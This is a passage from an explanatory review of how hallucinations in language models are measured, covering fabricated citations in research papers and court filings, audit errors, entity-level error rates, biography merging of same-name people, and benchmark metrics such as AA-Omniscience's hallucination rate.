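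The numbers at individual conferences are small but rising. *Testing Our Foundations*, with its strict definition, counts 3 invented references at the main computing education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers had at least one. Some organisers have begun rejecting submissions without review when they flag references as fabricated. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) draws on 957 flagged references from 688 such submissions, 647 of which were to ICLR, a leading AI conference. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks at the ACL 2026 conference found references to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers.

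### How 17% became 0.14%

In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. He withdrew the figure in November, after a reader's question prompted him to recheck it. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) attributes nearly all of the 17% to his own software.

The first audit used a program to extract references from PDF files. Text extracted from a PDF often loses the spaces between words, so a DOI could run into the text after it. The program then looked up a code such as "10.1145/3544548.3581340.URLhttps", found nothing, and recorded the identifier as invented. It also treated pieces of tables and captions as references, and it extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers.

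For the second audit, İlter read the references from the papers' source files. He kept "not found" separate from "not checked", so a failed search no longer counted as evidence of fabrication. Software verified 93% of the 9,281 references, and he reviewed 326 doubtful ones by hand with help from Claude. He judged 13 fabricated, or 0.14% of those he could check.

He also traced what had happened to the 939 references that the first audit had flagged:

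| What the flagged item was | Number |
|---|---|
| Real work, confirmed automatically | 652 |
| Real work with a wrong identifier, non-academic source, or not checkable | 42 |
| Reviewed by hand and not fabricated | 37 |
| No such reference in the paper's source file | 208 |

None of the 13 fabricated references was among the 939. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which the first audit had extracted nothing. The first audit was therefore wrong about individual references as well as the total, and correcting the overall rate could not have shown which references were invented.

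İlter gives a range of 0.08% to 0.25% for the new rate, but 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two papers, so another set of 50 papers could easily give a rate outside that range. Nobody else checked his verdicts, and he based most of them on the records his software found, without a separate search.

Zhao and colleagues also had to extract many arXiv references from PDFs. Their baseline corrects for extraction errors as long as extraction fails about as often now as it did before 2023. A single snapshot, such as İlter's first audit, has no baseline to correct for these errors.

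Ready-made checking tools have similar faults. Badalova and Mayr tested five on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker found 32 of the 33 but flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged fewer good references, 20, but found only 18 of the bad ones. If 0.14% of references were invented, a tool with RefChecker's error rates would raise more than 300 false alarms for every invented reference it caught.

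### What the invented references look like

The company GPTZero used its checking software to scan 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, another leading AI conference, and its staff confirmed 100 invented references in 53 of them. Ansari (2026) classified these references in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*.

| Category | References | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66 | "John Smith and Jane Doe" as authors of an article that the journal never published |
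| Partial corruption | 27 | a real paper with two authors missing, one added and the wrong conference |
| Hijacked identifier | 4 | a working arXiv number that belongs to a different paper |
| Placeholder | 2 | an author called "Firstname Lastname" |
| Plausible title | 1 | a title that suits a known researcher's work but does not exist |

Ansari gave each reference a second label, most often a plausible title (63) or a hijacked identifier (29). He concludes that every reference combined several kinds of deception. But he set out to give each reference two labels, so this result may come from his procedure. He also did all the labelling himself.

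Of İlter's 13 cases, by contrast, nine were *chimeric*, meaning that they combined parts of real publications, and he could not trace the other four to any real work. One chimeric reference gave the real name of a method, REPE, with the wrong title, authors and conference. Assembling references word by word, as described earlier, would produce such mixtures. Some of Ansari's total fabrications may also be mixtures whose sources nobody recognised, because he relied on GPTZero's notes while İlter searched for the original works.

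References that mix real and invented details are hard for software to catch. Eight of the 13 fabricated references İlter found had passed the first round of checks as partial matches, because their titles resembled real ones. Two carried the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted, so following the link would seem to confirm them. Real DOIs attached to invented references can mislead in the same way. When Linardon and colleagues looked up the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o had supplied with invented references, 21 led to real but unrelated articles. A checker therefore has to compare the title and authors at the link with those in the reference, as Topaz and colleagues did.

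A false reference can also spread from one paper to another. One of the 100 NeurIPS references had appeared in an earlier preprint by other authors, so a model may have learned it there. This seems uncommon. The 26 models tested on biomedical references rarely reproduced fabrications already in the literature and generally made up new ones.

### Real references that do not support the claim

A reference can be correct in every detail and still be misleading. If a biography says that Marie Curie was born in Kraków and cites one of her real papers on radium, a database search will show that the paper exists, but only someone who reads the paper will notice that it does not give her birthplace.

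None of the audits covers this problem. Zhao and colleagues believe it is more common than invented references, but nobody has a reliable way to measure it at scale. Some studies count the two together. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 reached expert level on an orthopaedic examination, but that a third of its references were "fabricated or misrepresented". Checking whether each reference exists would remove only the fabricated ones.

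Authors do not always read the papers they cite, and reviewers do not always check them. In Xu and colleagues' survey of researchers, 13 of 75 AI users said they had cited an AI-suggested paper without reading it, and 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. The sample is small, and people may understate such habits.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to show what the law is, so an invented decision can make an argument with no legal basis look supported. The first well-known example was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, when a New York court penalised a lawyer for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl and colleagues asked general chatbots about US federal cases and found that they gave false answers more than half the time.

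Legal publishers then built research tools that search a database of real cases before answering. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested several and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). These rates include answers that misstated the law or cited a real source that did not support the claim, so they don't measure how often the tools invented cases. The publishers may have changed their tools since the test, so the figures are a poor guide to current versions.

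Models that check legal citations can mistake a real citation for an invented one when it is missing from a database, as also happens with research papers. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested models on real citations missing from CourtListener, a free database of US court documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them as invented, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. Claude Code with Opus 4.8, an agent that can run its own searches, flagged 11%.

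The best-known count of court decisions about such errors comes from a public database that the lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin maintains. It has grown quickly:

| Date | Decisions in the database | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 712, about 90% of them from 2025 | Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) |
| April 2026 | more than 1,300, of which 800 in US courts | heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* |
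| 10 October 2026 | 2,184, of which 1,492 in the US | Vaquill |

Most of the decisions concern invented citations, but the database also includes other false material from AI and some cases where a court suspected AI use without confirming it. Charlotin says the database does not cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings.

Other counts cover different places, periods and kinds of case. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the United Kingdom in October 2026. A month later, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 25 cases in England and Wales for 2026 alone, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a barrister in a £16 million dispute between oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI had invented. This count also includes other kinds of undisclosed AI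 use, such as a police officer having Microsoft's Copilot draft a victim's statement.

The labels in Charlotin's database need checking. A researcher at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society selected 117 US cases that the database listed as involving lawyers or their staff. She removed one duplicate and two cases in which people had represented themselves.

None of these counts gives an error rate. The number of decisions $C$ depends on three things:

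$$C=N\,r\,d .$$

$N$ is the number of filings written with AI, $r$ is the share of them that contain invented material, and $d$ is the share of those that a judge notices and writes about. Only $C$, the number of resulting decisions, is known. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, 4% contain an invented case, and judges notice half of these and write a decision about each. That makes 20 decisions. If lawyers file 10,000 such documents the next year, 2% contain an invented case, and judges notice the same share, there are 100 decisions, five times as many even though the error rate has halved.

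The threefold growth of Charlotin's database since December 2025 could therefore come from more AI use, closer checking by judges and opposing parties, or more errors per filing. To estimate $r$, researchers would have to draw filings at random and check every case cited in them. They would also need to know which filings involved AI, which lawyers often do not disclose.

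## What an entity error rate says about the reliability of an answer

Most of the rates so far describe single names, but a reader usually wants to know whether a whole answer is safe to use. If each entity is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, an answer with $n$ entities contains at least one error with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

If $p$ is 1%, about 18% of answers with 20 entities contain at least one error, and about 70% of answers with 120 entities do. To bring the longer answers down to 18%, $p$ would have to fall to about 1 in 600.

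Real errors are not independent. Biographies of obscure people, for example, contain far more errors than biographies of famous ones, so most of the errors gather in some of the answers. The table shows three ways to spread the same overall error rate of 1%:

| Error rates of individual answers | Answers with an error, 20 entities each | Answers with an error, 120 entities each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% in every answer | 18% | 70% |
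| 5% in a fifth of answers, 0% in the rest | 13% | 20% |
| 20% in a twentieth of answers, 0% in the rest | 5% | 5% |

When the error rate varies between answers of equal length, the true share of answers with an error is always lower than the formula gives. At one extreme, every name in a bad answer is wrong, and only 1% of answers contain an error. At the other, the errors are spread as evenly as possible, and 20% of the shorter answers and all of the longer ones contain one.

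İlter's corrected audit covered 50 survey papers with an average of 186 references each, and found that 0.14% of the references were fabricated. If the fabrications had been independent, about 11 papers would have contained at least one. But 11 of the 13 fabrications were in two papers, so at most four papers contained any.

Counting bad answers directly is therefore safer than converting a mention-level rate, especially since the two measures can rank models differently, as they did for invented packages. Because errors cluster, an average rate is also a poor guide to any one answer. An answer about an obscure person is more likely than average to contain errors, but answers about famous people can be wrong too. The Bielik models registered famous athletes as familiar and still described many of them wrongly.

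### False statements made of correct names

An answer can have no wrong names and still be false or misleading. "Marie Curie supervised Gabriel Lippmann's doctorate" names the right two people but reverses their relationship. "Marie Curie did not discover polonium" is false because of the word "not". A biography that mentions her Nobel Prize in Physics but leaves out the one in Chemistry may contain only true statements, yet a reader may conclude that she won one prize. Omissions can be more common than inventions, as they were in the clinical notes that software drafted after listening to patient visits.

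A named-entity error rate does not count falsehoods that contain no names. For example, when Lee and colleagues gave their largest model the false statement that drinking too much alcohol prevents cancer, the model continued that eating too much red meat, sugar or fat also prevents it.

Wrong names and common misconceptions may follow different trends as models get larger. Lee and colleagues found that larger models made fewer entity errors, while an earlier study by Lin and colleagues found that larger models were generally less truthful about common misconceptions. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of knowledge tested, since their test concerned specific facts and Lin's concerned concepts.

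True statements can also be combined into a false one. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both halves are true, but "because" makes the sentence false. Splitting it into atomic facts would remove the "because", so checking each fact would miss the error.

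### Two people in one biography

Chiang and Lee mainly study a harder case, in which a model merges two people who share a name. Llama 2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is that of a swimmer, and the death year is that of an American football figure. Each fact is supported by one of their Wikipedia pages, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100%, though no such person existed.

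To measure how often models mix up people with the same name, the researchers picked 500 names at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list entities that share a name. Each name belonged to 4.6 entities on average. A search program retrieved five Wikipedia passages per name, and the models had to write a biography from these, with citations. The passage titles often identified the person, as in "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so the models had the information to tell people apart.

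Their measure, *D-FActScore*, sorts the atomic facts into groups. Two facts go into the same group if a reader with no other knowledge would think they were about the same person. Each group $A_{y,i}$ is then matched with the one Wikipedia page that fits it best, $C_i$, and only that page counts as support:

$$\text{D-FS}(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_i\sum_{a\in A_{y,i}}\mathbb{1}[\,C_i\text{ supports }a\,] .$$

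Three annotators scored 300 biographies, 100 from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would identify | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama 2 scores higher than Tulu 2 on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama 2 was good at copying sentences from the passages, which keeps individual facts correct, but poor at making clear that the sentences were about different people. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person.

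An automatic version of the measure ranked the three models in the same order but gave Llama 2 a score of 86.4%, so it showed only about half the drop that human annotators found. On all 500 names, it gave the 70-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models almost the same score.

The drop would be smaller for ordinary requests, because Chiang and Lee chose only names shared by more than one person, and the models date from 2023. But a search for a scientist with a common name could still cause the same mistake today, because the wider web, unlike Wikipedia, does not clearly label which person a page is about.

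Whether an entity count catches this depends on the checker. If the checker first decides that the biography is about the swimmer, "1970" counts as an entity error. A checker that accepts support from any page won't count it, and neither will one that only tests whether each citation supports its sentence.

### How well wrong names predict false text

Checking names is a good way to find false statements. Lee and colleagues justify their error rate by describing named entities as one of the core building blocks of a fact. If a sentence says who did what, where and when, most ways of making it false involve a wrong name or date. In the answers that Mishra and colleagues had annotated, wrong entities and invented things together made up 62% of the errors.

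The share of errors that involve entities gives a rough idea of how much more reliable an answer is if it passes an entity check. Suppose answers contain one error on average, scattered at random, and 62% of errors involve a wrong or invented entity. About 37% of all answers would be free of errors, compared with 68% of those that pass a check that catches every entity error. Passing the check nearly doubles the chance that an answer is fully correct, but almost a third of the answers that pass would still contain another kind of error.

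Direct comparisons of entity error rates with human judgement are rare. Lee and colleagues' error rate correlated at −0.77 with one careful annotator's judgements and at −0.46 with a majority vote that included two crowd workers. Squaring these correlations shows that the error rate accounts for 59% of the variation in the annotator's judgements and 21% of the variation in the majority vote. The second correlation is probably weaker because the crowd workers found the checking hard.

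Lee and colleagues also used a program that judges whether a sentence from Wikipedia implies the generated text. Its verdicts correlated with the same judgements at 0.81 and 0.47, so counting names had no special advantage. Both automatic measures and the annotators relied on Wikipedia, so all of them would count a true statement as false if it was missing from Wikipedia, which may inflate the agreement.

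The result may not carry over to newer models either. Lee and colleagues' models got a third to two-thirds of their names wrong in ordinary sampling, so there was a lot of variation to explain. A correlation is harder to find when nearly every text is good, as it was for Katwe and colleagues' entity index.

### Accuracy and hallucination rate

The best-known test of factual reliability on short questions is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The first version has 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The answers are short and exact, mostly names, dates, numbers and places, so a wrong answer is usually an entity error. Models have no search tools and are told to answer only if confident.

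The current version has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, so new scores are not comparable with old ones. Another model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If $c$, $q$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers in these four groups, the three measures are

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+q+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{q+i+a},\qquad \text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+q+i+a}.$$

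Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes the hallucination rate as how often a model answers incorrectly when it should have declined or admitted that it did not know. The rate leaves out the questions the model got right.

Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum reasoning setting leads the current standings, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between them is the share of questions it answers wrongly, about 12%. It fails to get 21% fully right, so its hallucination rate is about 12 in 21, or 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

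Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Three settings of Fable 5.2 have the highest net scores, from 64 to 67, so Gemini's net score must be 64 or lower. This implies that its accuracy is at most about 66%. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2 therefore gets at least 13 more right than Gemini, and about eight or more additional ones wrong.

A low hallucination rate does not mean that most of a model's answers are right. The next table, partly calculated from the published scores, adds the share that matters to someone who has just received an answer. It leaves out partly correct answers. Only the first three models can be compared with one another, because they were given the original test.

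| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate | Incorrect, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 57% | 13% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's, but an answer from Haiku was just as likely to be wrong. Haiku declined far more questions and answered far fewer correctly. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such a model suits work with search tools, because it can pass on the questions it cannot answer.

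The rate can also rise without any new errors. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines 28. Its hallucination rate is 30%, because it gave wrong answers to 12 of the 40 questions it did not get right. If training then teaches it the answers to 16 of the declined questions, it still gets 12 wrong, but now out of 24, so the rate rises to 50%.

This has an odd effect on Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models, in which accuracy is worth up to 10 points and a low hallucination rate up to 5. A model that answers 79% of the questions correctly and 12% incorrectly scores 10.04 of these 15 points. If it then correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined, its score would fall to 10.00.

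Net score avoids this problem, but a model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original test. Jackson and colleagues point out that no real model came close to doing this, since even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions.

Accuracy and hallucination rate have not always changed together from one model to the next. On the original test, Artificial Analysis measured accuracy at 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the newer model's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and was no less accurate.

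Claude models changed in the opposite direction. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead at the test's release to a low hallucination rate, but by June, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed Claude Fable 5's record score to accuracy. It also noted that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, had answered 9% of the questions in Fable 5's place. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain.

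### When one error outweighs many

Which of these models is more reliable depends on how serious a mistake is. The net score adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. Suppose Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy is 65%, close to the highest possible figure. It would then answer about 1.4% of the questions wrongly, and it would score higher than Fable 5.2 if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than 1.3 points. If its accuracy were 50%, the penalty would have to be more than about 2.9 points. Someone looking up film trivia could reasonably choose Fable, and someone looking up doses without a way to check them could choose Gemini.

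Errors within one answer also differ in how much harm they can do. Suppose two discharge summaries contain 40 entities each. The first gives the wrong dates for five past appointments, an error rate of 12.5%. The second has a rate of only 2.5%, but its single error is naming the allergy drug hydroxyzine instead of hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure. That error could leave a patient with untreated high blood pressure, while the wrong dates would mostly cause confusion.

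A metric could account for this by giving each error $j$ a weight $w_j$ for its likely harm and adding up the weights. In this example, the drug error counts as worse if its weight is more than five times that of a wrong date. The weights are hard to choose because the same error can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A wrong date, for example, matters a great deal if it records when a patient last took a blood thinner.

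FActScore, the named-entity error rate and the net score all weight errors equally. The medical studies that consider harm mostly sort errors by severity and report the serious ones separately, as Allaf and Ozcan did for answers about orthodontics.

Another solution is a cut-off, which Artificial Analysis uses in Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work. Models produce documents for 120 tasks, and three AI judges grade them against a list of criteria. A document with a *material* hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion. This avoids deciding how many wrong dates equal one invented contract clause, but someone still has to judge which errors are material, and a document with one such error scores the same as a document with ten.

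Serious errors are also harder to measure because they are rarer. If one answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous drug error, a test with 1,000 independent answers has a 37% chance of containing no such error.

### Confident errors and admitted doubt

The danger of an error also depends on whether the reader is warned. In October 2026, Kim and colleagues criticised research on hallucination for grouping confident errors with answers that express doubt. Of the 24 lead authors of hallucination papers they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should separate the two, but only four said their own work had.

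They propose to sort wrong answers by asking the same question again, with different wordings, instructions and sampling settings that add no information:

- If the model gets it right at least once, the error is a *semantic illusion*. The name comes from people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that it was Noah.
- If it never gets it right but admits doubt at least once, the result counts as *expressed uncertainty*.
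- If it is wrong and confident every time, the error is a *confabulation*.

Kim and colleagues tried this on quiz questions with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B:

| Instructions used when asking again | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| Answer only, plus one that allows "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Seven uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions and 2% to 4% of the confabulations that they had flagged. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations. The difference between these categories resembles Calderon and colleagues' distinction between facts that a model has stored but cannot recall and facts that it never stored.

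A single error rate doesn't show what would correct the errors. Two models could both get 10% of their names wrong, but one might need only a second attempt while the other needed a database. Kim and colleagues recommend trying about ten rewordings before adding outside knowledge.

Kim and colleagues' criticism of detectors is less convincing. They conclude that the seven methods mostly detect the wrong thing, because the methods gave their highest suspicion scores to expressed uncertainty, which they do not count as hallucination. But they assign that label to the question, not to the answer the detector scored. If a model answers the original question wrongly and with full confidence, then says "I don't know" in one of the repeats, the case counts as expressed uncertainty. The table shows how much this matters, since one extra instruction moved most of the confabulations into that column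 while the original answers stayed the same. A detector that flagged those answers may have been catching confident errors.

The label "semantic illusion" is also applied generously, because it requires only one correct answer. In the median case, the models got the question right in only 13% to 17% of the rewordings, so some of these correct answers may be lucky guesses. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the labels depend on how many versions of a question they try, and that trying more can only reduce the number labeled confabulations.

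AA-Omniscience already separates abstentions from errors, which is part of their advice. But it counts an answer as not attempted only if the model gives no answer, so if 1935 is wrong, "I'm not sure, but maybe 1935" counts as an error just as a plain "1935" does. The model also gets only one attempt at each question, so the results cannot show whether a second would have helped. Leaving every doubtful response out of the error count would miss other errors, since Jung and Gonen found false details even in responses that counted as abstentions.
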